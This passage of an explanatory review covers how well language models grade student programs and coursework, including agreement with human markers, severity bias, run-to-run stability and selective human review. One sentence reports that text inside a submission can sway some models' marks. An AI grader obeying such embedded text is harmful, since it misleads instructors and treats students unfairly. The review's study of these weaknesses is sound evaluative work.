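The bottom row contradicts each bold verdict, so every model is wrong at least once. A similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

But this ground truth comes from the models' own answers, not from what the programs do. Whether `largest` works depends on the exercise and the rules of Python, which nobody designed to contradict a model. The theorem shows that no model can be right for every possible ground truth, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about beginners' exercises.

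No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. This rules out a perfect autograder of any kind, but a course can avoid most of the problem by setting a time limit.

A model can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate. The number of programs with at most 2,000 characters is finite, so a model could judge all of them correctly and make all its mistakes on longer ones. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as desired, even though the model still fails on infinitely many inputs. The proof concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't give an error rate for any existing model.

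Kalai and colleagues object that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to imitate text. A system that looks up the answers to a fixed set of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it would be of little use as a grader.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they say that their general theorem doesn't apply once a model has outside tools or knowledge. Their work also doesn't cover mistakes on problems a model can compute, such as checking a six-line loop. The theorem applied equally to Jin and Chen's models and to the newer ones in Farrag's replication, but the newer ones raised far fewer false alarms on the same programs, so only measurement can show how often a model will be wrong about student code.

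### Why models miss real errors

Missed errors have some of the same causes. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and 35% of the faulty Python ones. The researchers attributed 37% of their 120 missed errors to wrong behaviour that the model failed to detect, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required. Another 32% came from missing context, for example when a function had to use a particular object from the surrounding project. Ambiguous requirements account for the 27% mentioned earlier.

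Missing context is probably less important for introductory exercises, where a function usually stands alone. It also doesn't explain all of the models' mistakes in this study, since they did no better overall when the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 138 exercises that needed no outside code.

GPT-4 Turbo did much better with planted bugs. It rejected at least 88% of the functions in which the researchers had changed something to create a bug. The faulty functions that it so often accepted had all come from models trying to solve the exercise, so they probably looked like solutions. Students also write faulty programs that look right:

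```python
def largest(values):
    best = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

This function has sensible names, a familiar loop and a correctly placed `return`. It works for every list with at least one positive number, but for `[-4, -1, -7]` it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Strong models can probably recognize this mistake, but the names could mislead them when a mistake is less common. Shen and colleagues found that models' answers often followed the meaning that a misleading name suggested. If models rely on how familiar a program looks, they will tend to reject correct programs that look strange and accept faulty ones that look normal.

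### Which causes a course can remove

Running the student's program removes mistakes about what the program does, and unusual names or layout can't affect the result. Running it also helps with vague claims, which make up nearly half of the explanations in Jin and Chen's study. They suggest requiring the model to quote the requirement that the program breaks and to give an input that proves it. Software can then run the program on that input and discard the complaint if the program returns the right answer.

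A model can get the expected answer wrong, as it did in many of the tests in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*. A course therefore needs a reference solution or a trusted test suite to check those answers.

Better prompts can reduce the pressure to find something. A prompt can ask whether there are any errors, offer "none" as a normal answer, request the reasoning before the verdict and separate confirmed faults from suggestions about style. It can also set a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests of language models. Under their rule, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

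*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a false report costs nine points, so the model should report a fault only when it is more than 90% sure. This works only if the model can judge its own certainty, and a stricter threshold will also hide some real errors.

Context in the prompt can prevent many complaints about professional habits and untaught material. The prompt can list the topics covered so far, the permitted functions and the inputs that a program must handle, but somebody who knows the course has to write that list and keep it up to date. Running `largest([])` shows that the function crashes on an empty list, but not whether the instructor meant to allow one. The instructor can settle that for every student by adding "the list contains at least one number" to the exercise. Other questions arise only after students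 submit. For example, if a working program avoids the loop that students were meant to practise, someone who knows the purpose of the exercise has to decide whether to accept it.

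## Comparing model marks with human marks

Researchers test models as graders by having them grade work that instructors or TAs have already marked, then measuring how closely the two sets of marks agree. The results range from almost perfect agreement to none, partly because the studies measure agreement in different ways.

### Why one figure is not enough

Suppose a human and a model mark the same five students out of 100. The last two columns show what happens if the course adds 40.2 points to each of the model's marks.

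| Student | Human | Model | Model + 40.2 | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 80.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 70 | 32 | 72.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 90 | 48 | 88.2 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 60.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 85 | 44 | 84.2 | −0.8 |

The model's marks correlate almost perfectly with the human marks (0.995), but they are much lower. Its highest mark is 48, so with a pass mark of 50 it would fail all five students. Its severity bias is −40.2 (a minus sign means that the model is harsher than the human). Adding 40.2 to each of the model's marks reduces the mean absolute error to about 1 point.

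A straight-line adjustment of the model's marks works well only when their correlation (*r*) with the human marks is very high. After the best such adjustment, the typical remaining error is √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of the human marks, which measures how far those marks usually lie from their average. The remaining error is 10% of the standard deviation for a correlation of 0.995, 44% for 0.9, and 71% for 0.7. Giving every student the class average would leave an error of 100%, so a model with a correlation of 0.7 reduces that error by less than a third.

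Some papers use a single figure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), to measure agreement on both the order and the level of marks. In its strict form, the ICC is 1 only if two graders give identical marks, and it falls when one grader is harsher. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) used it to compare 18 models with teachers on 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1. Claude Haiku 3.5 came closest to the teachers, with an ICC of 0.47, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.38.

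However, the teachers' average mark was 0.73, Haiku's was 0.61 and GPT-5's was 0.41. These averages and the spread of the marks imply that both models' marks had an ordinary correlation of about 0.49 with the teachers' marks. Haiku was less strict than GPT-5 but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Both models are now outdated, but any model's strictness can be confused with its ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

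### Seven current models against teaching assistants

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) compared marks from seven models that were current in November 2026 with marks from TAs. The models marked 56 projects on 22 criteria worth 100 points in total. The projects came from an assignment in which third-year statistics students choose a question, obtain data, write R or Python code to clean and analyse it, and report their findings in a short paper.

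| Grader | Correlation with TAs | Mean absolute error | Severity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | 41.4 | −41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | 22.3 | −21.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | 41.0 | −40.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | 13.9 | −10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | 27.7 | −26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | 48.1 | −48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | 0.46 | 14.0 | −6.3 |

Every model was harsher than the TAs. GPT-6 Sol almost never gave a project a higher mark than the TA did, since its mean absolute error equals the size of its bias. Haiku had the lowest correlation, and its bias was the smallest because many of its errors were in opposite directions and cancelled out. Five of the seven correlations lie between 0.68 and 0.74, and with only 56 projects these differences could easily be chance. But the biases of those five models range from −10 to −41.

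Opus resembles the model in the worked example, with a bias of about −41, but a correction would help it much less. Its marks have a correlation of 0.74 with the TAs' marks, so about two-thirds of the spread in the TAs' marks would remain as error.

The models may have marked more harshly because they had no execution report (a record of which scripts ran and whether the paper rendered) and used a slightly modified rubric. In the main part of the study, where models wrote the projects, the rubric gave zero on several criteria if the paper failed to render. A grader that can't see whether a student's paper rendered might assume that it didn't.

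But the missing report can't fully explain the differences between models. When all seven marked the same model-written projects with execution reports, Opus gave an average of 55%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku gave 78%, so the strictness seems to come from the model itself. Every grader except Haiku ranked these projects similarly, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. These correlations are higher than any model's correlation with the TAs, but the model-written projects also varied more obviously in quality, since over a quarter of the first versions did not run.

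Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project that a model had written. The original averaged 95%. A copy with a wrong main result still averaged 92%, as did one whose tests checked nothing. Only made-up data changed the mark substantially. Six models gave that copy zero, and Haiku gave it 100%. No TA marked these copies, so a human might have been just as lenient. The rubric spreads its points over 26 criteria, so a serious mistake in one place loses few marks. Because most of the criteria are about the paper, the comparison with TAs is only indirect evidence about marking programs.

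### Correcting the bias

The worked example assumes that the bias is the same for every student. In Zhao and colleagues' study of software questions, three models had similar correlations with instructors (0.785 to 0.815), but their biases ranged from 0.55 points too low to 1.28 points too high on a ten-point scale. The bias also varied by topic. DeepSeek marked answers about software architecture 1.16 points too low and answers about Spring Boot, a Java framework, 0.32 points too high. Adding a constant based on the architecture questions would have made its Spring Boot marks worse.

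Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested corrections for bias in models' marks on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They estimated each model's bias on a fifth of the assignments and applied the correction to the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding 3.9 points reduced the mean absolute error from 7.4 to 6.7 points out of 100.

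Most of the error remained because the models squeezed their marks towards the middle. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models typically put them about 3 points apart. Averaging the three models' marks did not help much. The averaged marks were 11.6 points too high for work that humans marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for first-class work, which in Britain means 70 or above. Stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread raised its mean absolute error to 7.6, because stretching also enlarges individual mistakes.

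### A pilot with no agreement

Mark My Works is an autograder that combines unit tests with a model's judgment of each part of a rubric. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) describes a pilot in a first-year engineering course at UNSW Canberra. Students submitted Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with written explanations. On 79 submissions, the correlation between the system's marks and the tutors' was −0.177. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.38 to 0.05, so even a modest positive correlation is unlikely.

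The system's marks averaged 59.95 across 79 submissions, and the tutors' averaged 80.53 across a different set of 184. The line that Qiu and colleagues fitted to the paired marks implies that the tutors' average mark for the system's 79 submissions was about 79, so the system was probably about 19 points harsher on the same work. The system processed 120 submissions, but the analysis leaves out 41 that it flagged for manual review and gave a preliminary zero, which an instructor would still have had to mark.

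Qiu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that the tutors' and the system's marks have similar distributions, both bunched towards the top with a tail of low marks, and that this suggests the two recognise comparable levels of quality. But a distribution shows how many students received each mark, not which students received it. Suppose a second human gives the five students in the worked example 90, 85, 80, 70 and 60, where the first gave 80, 70, 90, 60 and 85. Both graders used the same five marks, so their distributions are identical, but the correlation between their marks is 0.01.

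If the system had tended to give higher marks to the work that the tutors marked higher, the correlation would have been positive, even if one marked more strictly than the other. Qiu and colleagues also stretched the system's marks to a scale from 0 to 100 before comparing the distributions, but this did not change the order of the students.

One suggested explanation is that the tutors and the system have different philosophies of evaluation, but a technical fault may also explain part of the result. In one published example, the tutor's comment praises the documentation, while the model's feedback reports that the notebook's code and text are missing. The 79 submissions had supposedly passed a check for completeness, so the software may have failed to send some of them to the model, in which case the correlation partly reflects that failure.

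### Command-line exams

Agreement was much better in a study of short exam answers. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,200 answers in which second-year students at the University of Vigo wrote Linux commands for tasks such as copying files or changing permissions. Three experienced instructors marked every answer independently. Four models then marked the same answers twice, once with the instructors' rubric and once without it.

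| Grader | Correlation, no rubric | Correlation, with rubric | Students failed, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.811 | 0.867 | 47.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.787 | 0.850 | 37.9% |
| GLM 5 | 0.795 | 0.845 | 48.3% |
| Instructors (with each other) | | 0.949 | 42.5% |

With the rubric, the models' average exam grades were between 5.0 and 5.4 out of 10, close to the instructors' 5.4. The share of students who would have failed still varied, from 38% with GPT to 48% with GLM, compared with 39% to 45% among the three instructors. On questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 points, Gemini's mean absolute error was 0.10 points per question, compared with 0.03 between instructors.

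The models made some errors because they marked each question separately. If a student created a file under an unexpected name in one question and used that name correctly in the next, the models sometimes deducted marks because the name did not match the sample solution. An instructor reading the whole exam would see that the answers were consistent. Including the earlier answers in the prompt might help, but Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues doubt that it would fully solve the problem.

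They also conclude that agreement falls as questions get harder and that instructors should check the harder half. Their figures only weakly support this. With the rubric, Gemini's ICC was 0.89 on the easiest of four difficulty levels and 0.88 on the hardest, and Claude agreed more closely with the instructors on the hardest level than on the second-easiest. Instructors who checked only the harder half would miss many of the errors.

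### Class diagrams and other exams

A class diagram shows the classes in a program and how they relate. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), six open models marked 92 class diagrams from a first-year software design exam. The rubric had 40 one-point criteria, such as whether the diagram contained a "Charging Station" class. Software converted each diagram to text for the models. The models' totals correlated with the teaching assistants' totals at 0.72 to 0.80, and the mean absolute error was between 3.2 and 4.4 points out of 40.

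Many disagreements don't show up in the totals. The best model, GLM 4.7, matched the TA on 88.6% of the criteria, so it differed on four or five criteria in the average diagram. Some of these errors cancelled out in the total, which is fine if only the mark matters, but a student who reads the feedback will see each wrong deduction.

Accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. It was 97.5% for whether a class was present, 82.7% for how many objects of one class can belong to another, and about 55% for some criteria about a class that the exam text introduced late. Five of the six models were clearly harsher than the TAs. The harshest, Qwen3-80B, gave too few marks 5.6 times as often as too many.

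The highest correlation comes from a handwritten computer graphics exam at a Saudi university. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the marking scheme, grading rules and output format. Its marks correlated with the instructor's at 0.97 and were on average 0.68 points higher out of 20. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the comparison covers only 20 exam papers and AlGhamdi was both the study's author and the only human grader. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bernik, Radošević and Čep, which found a high correlation between model and instructor marks across several programming courses with structured rubrics.

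### What goes with higher agreement

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause. The direct evidence comes from experiments that changed one thing at a time.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues tested prompts with and without a rubric. Adding the rubric raised every model's correlation by 0.05 to 0.06, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst model. Both prompts, as printed in the paper, contained the correct answer, so the gain came from the marking rules. Jukiewicz, whose prompt had no question-specific rubrics, cites a 2025 study by Pathak and colleagues in which such rubrics clearly outperformed general ones on varied algorithm exercises, but not on more uniform object-oriented ones.

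But a long rubric isn't enough. Mark My Works divided one assignment into 24 separately marked parts, and Alexander's graders had 22 criteria. Corsi and colleagues found that giving the models the full university rubric improved none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. A criterion such as "coherent and concise" still leaves the decision to the grader. The command-line rubric instead lists the accepted solutions for each question, common mistakes and the deduction for each mistake. For the faulty `largest` function, a useful rubric would state how many points to deduct for a `return` inside the loop.

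The type of task matters for the same reason. Grading a command or a class in a diagram requires a small decision that usually has a right answer, while grading a data science project or a psychology essay requires making many judgments about quality and weighing them against each other.

Marked examples might convey a course's standards better than rules, but few of these studies tried them. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier work by Yancey and others, in which GPT-4 approached human levels of agreement on short essays by language learners only after seeing such examples. In their own experiment, Corsi and colleagues gave the models no marked assignments but told them how common each mark was at the university. This reduced Claude's and Gemini's average error by about half a point and had no effect on GPT's.

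The correlation also depends on the spread of marks in a class, even when the grader stays the same. Suppose a model's marks differ from the human marks by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the human marks have a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation will be *s*/√(*s*² + 10²). In a mixed class with *s* = 20, that is 0.89. In a class where nearly everyone does well and *s* = 5, it is 0.45.

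This effect may partly explain the success with command-line exams, because about three-quarters of the answers received either full marks or zero. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models' marks had almost no correlation with human marks on mathematics answers, probably because the models gave nearly every answer close to full marks. On programming answers, the correlation was about 0.48. But a narrow range of marks can't explain the result of *Mark My Works*, since the tutors' marks had a standard deviation of 13 points.

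A good result in one course may not carry over to another. Corsi and colleagues ran the same three models with the same settings at all three universities. GPT-5.4 had the highest rank correlation of the three models at Cambridge (0.67) and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan (0.34). The best prompt also differed by model, and Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt. The assignments were in psychology, but programming instructors have no reason to assume that their own marks will be easier to predict, so they need to compare the model with their own graders on their own assignments.

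### How far human graders agree

A model can't agree closely with human graders if those graders don't agree with each other. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) asked 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, to grade first-year Java projects that simulated predators and prey. The graders were in groups of four, and each member of a group graded the same projects with the same rubric. They gave separate letter grades for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation.

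The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Average alpha was 0.22 for correctness and below 0.1 for the other three skills. Four graders gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Two graders penalised this heavily, while the other two concentrated on the extra features.

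These figures probably make human graders look worse than they are. Most of the grades were high, and alpha gives low values when marks bunch together. Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by this problem, averaged 0.63 for correctness, still below the threshold. Of the 28 graders, 21 had never graded before. That is common among TAs, but experienced staff may do better.

The three instructors in the command-line study agreed far more closely, with a correlation of 0.949. They were marking short answers with a rubric that the course had refined over several terms. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations from 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers in psychology. Agreement between human markers seems to depend on the task and the rubric, much as agreement between humans and models does.

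Disagreement between human graders limits how highly a model's marks can correlate with theirs. If two equally good graders' marks correlate at *h* and their errors are independent, even a perfect grader, who always gave the deserved mark, would correlate with each of them at only √*h*. For *h* = 0.949 the limit is 0.97, so the models in the command-line study really were worse than the instructors. The comparison slightly favored the models, because it used the consensus of three instructors, which contains less random error than one person's marks.

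When *h* = 0.55, the limit is 0.74, which is the correlation Opus achieved with Alexander's TAs. If those TAs' marks would have correlated with each other at 0.55, no grader could have done better. If they would have correlated at 0.9, Opus was clearly worse than a second TA. Nobody measured the correlation between the TAs, so Opus's correlation with them can't show on its own which is true. Most of the other comparisons have the same problem. In the class diagram study, three TAs divided the diagrams among themselves, and AlGhamdi graded alone. Only Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues had several people mark all of the work.

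Agreement between models doesn't show that their marks are correct. Jukiewicz found that most of the 18 models agreed well with the models' majority mark, 12 of them with ICCs above 0.8, and suggested that the teachers' marks might be at fault. Teachers do get tired or lenient, but models can share mistakes. In the psychology study, the three models' errors still correlated with each other at 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers accounted for the human mark.

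Random disagreement between TAs also can't explain a bias of −41, because it would mostly average out over 56 projects. The TAs and the model must have applied different standards. The TAs may have been too generous, or the model may have expected professional work from students. The figures don't show who was right. A course that wants to use the model's marks has to decide which standard to apply.

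## Repeatability and confidence of marks

A grader has to apply a course's chosen standard the same way every time. A test suite normally gives an unchanged program the same result on every run, but a language model may give it 8 out of 10 today and 7 tomorrow. If the pass mark lies between the two, the student passes or fails by chance.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Higher temperatures make its answers more varied.

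### A notebook autograder in a small course

In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) describe an autograder for Jupyter notebooks that they used in a machine learning course with 24 students. In their running example, a student removes one input from a predictive model, such as the number of bedrooms, retrains the model, and explains how its error changed. A fixed answer key would not work because the student could reasonably remove any of several inputs, and the right explanation depends on which one they choose.

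The system uses a language model to turn the instructor's reference solution into a rubric of point deductions. A second pass loosens criteria that demand exactly what the reference did. For example, "remove the number of bedrooms" becomes "remove any input and justify the choice". An instructor then checks and edits the rubric.

The model grades related questions together, usually two to four at a time, so it can judge later answers against the student's earlier choices. For each question it returns a mark, feedback, a confidence label (low, medium or high) and a flag if the answer needs review. An instructor checks the results before students see them and can start with the low-confidence answers.

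To measure run-to-run stability, Hajizada and colleagues had four OpenAI models, all now outdated, grade the 23 notebooks from the first homework five times:

| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest range for one student | Confidence labels that changed | Cost of grading the class once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point | 0.0% | $2.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points | 1.0% | $0.51 |
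| GPT-5 mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points | 9.7% | $0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points | 7.9% | $3.62 |

Hajizada and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to temperature. The GPT-4.1 models ran at 0, but the GPT-5 models did not allow a setting below 1. The models also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not run GPT-4.1 at temperature 1 to separate the causes.

Identical totals are a demanding test because the homework had 26 questions, and a changed mark on any one of them usually changes the total. If marks vary independently between questions and changes never cancel out, a model that gives the same mark in all five runs for 98.4% of answers will give about 65% of students an identical total. At 92.5%, only 13% of students will get an identical total. GPT-5 was therefore probably consistent on most questions, even though nearly every student's total changed.

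GPT-4.1's confidence labels never changed, but that doesn't show they are informative, since a model that labelled every mark "high" would be just as stable. The study doesn't report whether low-confidence marks were wrong more often, so it gives instructors no evidence that checking those marks first would find errors sooner.

GPT-4.1 mini's marks agreed well with those of two instructors, who independently graded five students' homework. Across 130 question-level marks, the instructors' kappa with each other was 0.77, and the model's kappas with them were 0.87 and 0.84. This comparison covers only five students and one run of the model, and the two instructors were also the system's authors.

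A larger comparison used 171 archived submissions from nine lab tests that teaching staff had already marked. The correlation between GPT-4.1's marks and the staff marks ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, and the mean absolute error ranged from about 4% to 20% of the available marks. Even the lab with the 20% error had a correlation of 0.93.

Grading the class by hand would take an estimated ten hours. Grading it once with GPT-4.1 cost $2.41, plus 15 to 30 minutes per assignment to review the rubric. Instructors also checked every mark, but Hajizada and colleagues did not measure how long this took, so the real saving is unknown. They also acknowledge that they studied one small course and one model provider, and that only seven students answered their survey. Their tests showed that text inside a submission can influence the marks some models give.

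### What affects stability

A model can give the same answer different marks even at temperature 0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models regraded a small set of Thai bar exam answers three times at this setting. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two computer science exams and found that repeatability at temperature 0 did not carry over from one exam to the other.

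The type of question can affect the repeatability of marks more than the temperature does. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that 91% to 97% of marks on structured questions were identical across five runs, even at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8. On essays marked out of 20, only about 10% of marks were identical at temperature 0.

Dividing a question into yes-or-no criteria seems to help for the same reason. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exam marked this way, in which 49% of 435 students got the same total in all four runs. In 77% of comparisons between two runs, a student's totals differed by at most one point out of 40. Most of the remaining variation came from ambiguous answers.

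Regrading a fixed piece of work measures only part of the chance variation in a student's mark. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of AI-run oral exams about code, the component that reviews the code gave almost identical scores across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But a second exam would bring different questions and answers, and the study could not estimate how much that would change the mark.

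Marks can vary more on open-ended projects. When the models in Alexander's study graded the same model-written project three times, the marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and were identical for only 12% of projects. This variation matters if students can revise and resubmit. In the last round of revisions, 51% of the changes in marks were smaller than the grader's own variation, so an apparent improvement could easily have been noise.

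Human graders vary too. In one exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, two people independently marked each of the 570 students, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, or about 7%. In a course with several TAs, marks may vary more between graders than a model's marks vary between runs.

### Changing the model or the conversation

The choice of model can also change a student's mark. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 reports by graduate students in a software engineering course. The reports discussed research papers, so the results are only indirect evidence about how LLMs grade programs. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-oss-120b each graded every report three times at temperature 0.

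Zhou and colleagues used a form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that ignores differences in graders' overall strictness. Agreement between Grok's runs was moderate, with a lowest ICC of 0.67, and agreement between GPT-oss's runs was lower. The two models agreed poorly with each other, with ICCs below 0.5, and their grades also differed significantly in level.

Averaging a model's three runs did not reliably help it identify weak reports. TAs had given 29 of the reports a B or lower, and a random ranking would place about 20% of those in the bottom fifth. GPT-oss placed 24% to 28% of them there in single runs, but only 17% when its three runs were averaged. Grok placed 24% to 31% there in single runs and 24% when averaged. Neither model did much better than chance, although only one TA had marked each report, and another TA might have given low grades to different reports.

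Zhou and colleagues then had Grok grade 50 of the reports with all its earlier grading still in the conversation. Its grades differed significantly from those it gave in separate conversations. Reversing the order of the reports did not significantly change the overall level of the grades, but the ICC between the two orders was only 0.53, so a report's position in the order may have affected its grade.

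Zhou and colleagues describe this as a systematic drift away from the human graders' standards. The grades clearly shifted, but the evidence that they moved away from the human marks is weak. Only 12 of the 50 reports had low human grades. The model placed five of these 12 in the bottom fifth when it graded in separate conversations, and four or three when it graded in long conversations, depending on the order. A course can easily avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each submission.

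### Selective review

Variation between runs may show which marks need checking. In selective review, a model grades each answer several times, and the most common mark becomes the proposed one. If enough runs give that mark, the course accepts it. Otherwise, a person marks the answer.

Suppose a model grades `largest` 20 times and the course requires 70% agreement. If 17 runs give 8 out of 10 and three give 6, agreement is 85% and the course accepts the 8. If 11 runs give 8 and nine give 6, agreement is 55%, so a TA decides.

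The threshold determines how much time the method saves and how many errors it leaves. In an invented class, 1,200 answers each need one minute of marking, or 20 hours in total. The model's most common mark is wrong for 120 answers, and a person marks 5% of answers wrongly. A 70% threshold sends 240 answers to a person, including 80 that the model got wrong, which saves 16 hours and leaves 52 errors. Requiring all 20 runs to agree sends 480 answers, including 100 that the model got wrong, which saves 12 hours and leaves 44 errors.

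| Method | Hours of marking | Hours saved | Model errors accepted | Human errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 20 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Review below 70% agreement | 4 | 16 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Review unless all runs agree | 8 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Person marks everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Selective review can therefore leave fewer errors than marking everything by hand, if the model is usually right when its runs agree. But staff using the 70% threshold would see only the 240 answers sent for review, and they could not find the 40 errors among the other 960 from the agreement figures.

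Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested the method on work by 46 graduate students in an introductory programming course for psychologists. The five assignments had 130 questions, including open questions and coding exercises in R and Python. Each question was marked from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b) graded every answer 20 times. The researchers used the first assignment to choose a threshold of 70% and the other four to test it.

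The method worked best when it pooled the three models' marks. After review, the estimated chance that a mark was correct was 93%, within the human graders' range of 91% to 95%. On the four test assignments, 85% to 91% of students' grades fell within the range of grades that the human graders would have given. Without review, only 26% to 56% did, and one student's grade was 3.2 points too low on a ten-point scale. The largest error with review was 0.4 points.

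The pooled method saved 26% to 58% of the marking time, depending on the assignment and the grader. On the third assignment, one grader would have spent 163 minutes instead of 323. Korthals and colleagues report savings of 40% to 90% in their abstract, but that range includes single models, which sent fewer answers for review. GPT-5 nano alone saved 40% to 80% of the time on the test assignments but left errors of up to 1.9 grade points. A large saving can therefore mean that a model repeats its mistakes too consistently for the method to catch them.

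A follow-up with the full GPT-5, which graded each answer seven times, shows a similar trade-off. Review would have taken one grader 52 minutes instead of 748, 93% less time, and 87% of the final course grades fell within the human range. Pooling GPT-5 with two weaker models sent more answers to review. It raised the share of grades within the range to 96% but reduced the time saved to about 40%.

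Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models such as GPT-5 might eventually make human oversight of grading unnecessary. Without human review, the marks GPT-5 gave most often put 78% of course grades within the human range, and the largest error was 0.6 points. These errors are small, but they come from one course with 46 students, and the researchers had already revised the rubrics to prevent model mistakes.

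The test also favoured human review because it only simulated that review. The researchers replaced each flagged mark with one that a human grader had already given, and those same graders' marks were used to define the correct marks. Real reviewers who see the model's mark first may miss errors that the simulation corrected.

### Consistent errors

Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that every run makes, such as consistently harsh marking. If a model gives `largest` 0 out of 10 in all 20 runs when the rubric awards 8, its agreement is 100%, so the mark looks certain and selective review accepts it.

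The effect of repetition is easy to calculate. Suppose a model marks every student *b* points too low, and its marks also vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of *s*. If the course averages *k* runs, the typical error is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*k*).

With a bias of *b* = 10 points and a spread between runs of *s* = 4 points, one run has a typical error of 10.8 points. Averaging 20 runs reduces this only to 10.04, because it removes most of the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. In Alexander's study, GPT-6 Sol's marks varied least between runs, by about 2 points, but they were also the harshest in the comparison with TAs, at 48 points too low.

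In a more extreme case, Habibullah and colleagues told 17 open models to give the lowest defensible mark and no partial credit for code that did not run correctly. On one exam, where the human marks averaged about 26 out of 35, this instruction made 14 of the models much less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small gave zero to all or nearly all of the 570 students. Marks like these would pass any agreement threshold. The strongest commercial models became stricter but did not fail in this way.

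A rubric can also cause repeated errors, because a model that reads it too literally will probably do so in every run. One rubric in the course that Korthals and colleagues studied took a point from students who did not explicitly mention division by zero. In earlier work, GPT-4o often deducted the point even when students had written that "you cannot divide by 0", and 45% of the marks for that question were wrong. After the researchers reworded the rubric to accept any explanation of the idea, the error rate was 14%, although they also used different models.

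To find such errors, course staff need to mark some of the work that the model marked with apparent confidence. In the invented class, one person could mark a random 60 of the 960 accepted answers in an hour. If 40 of the 960 marks were wrong, a person who recognised every wrong mark in the sample would find at least one about 92% of the time. If the sample contains no wrong marks, staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted marks are wrong.

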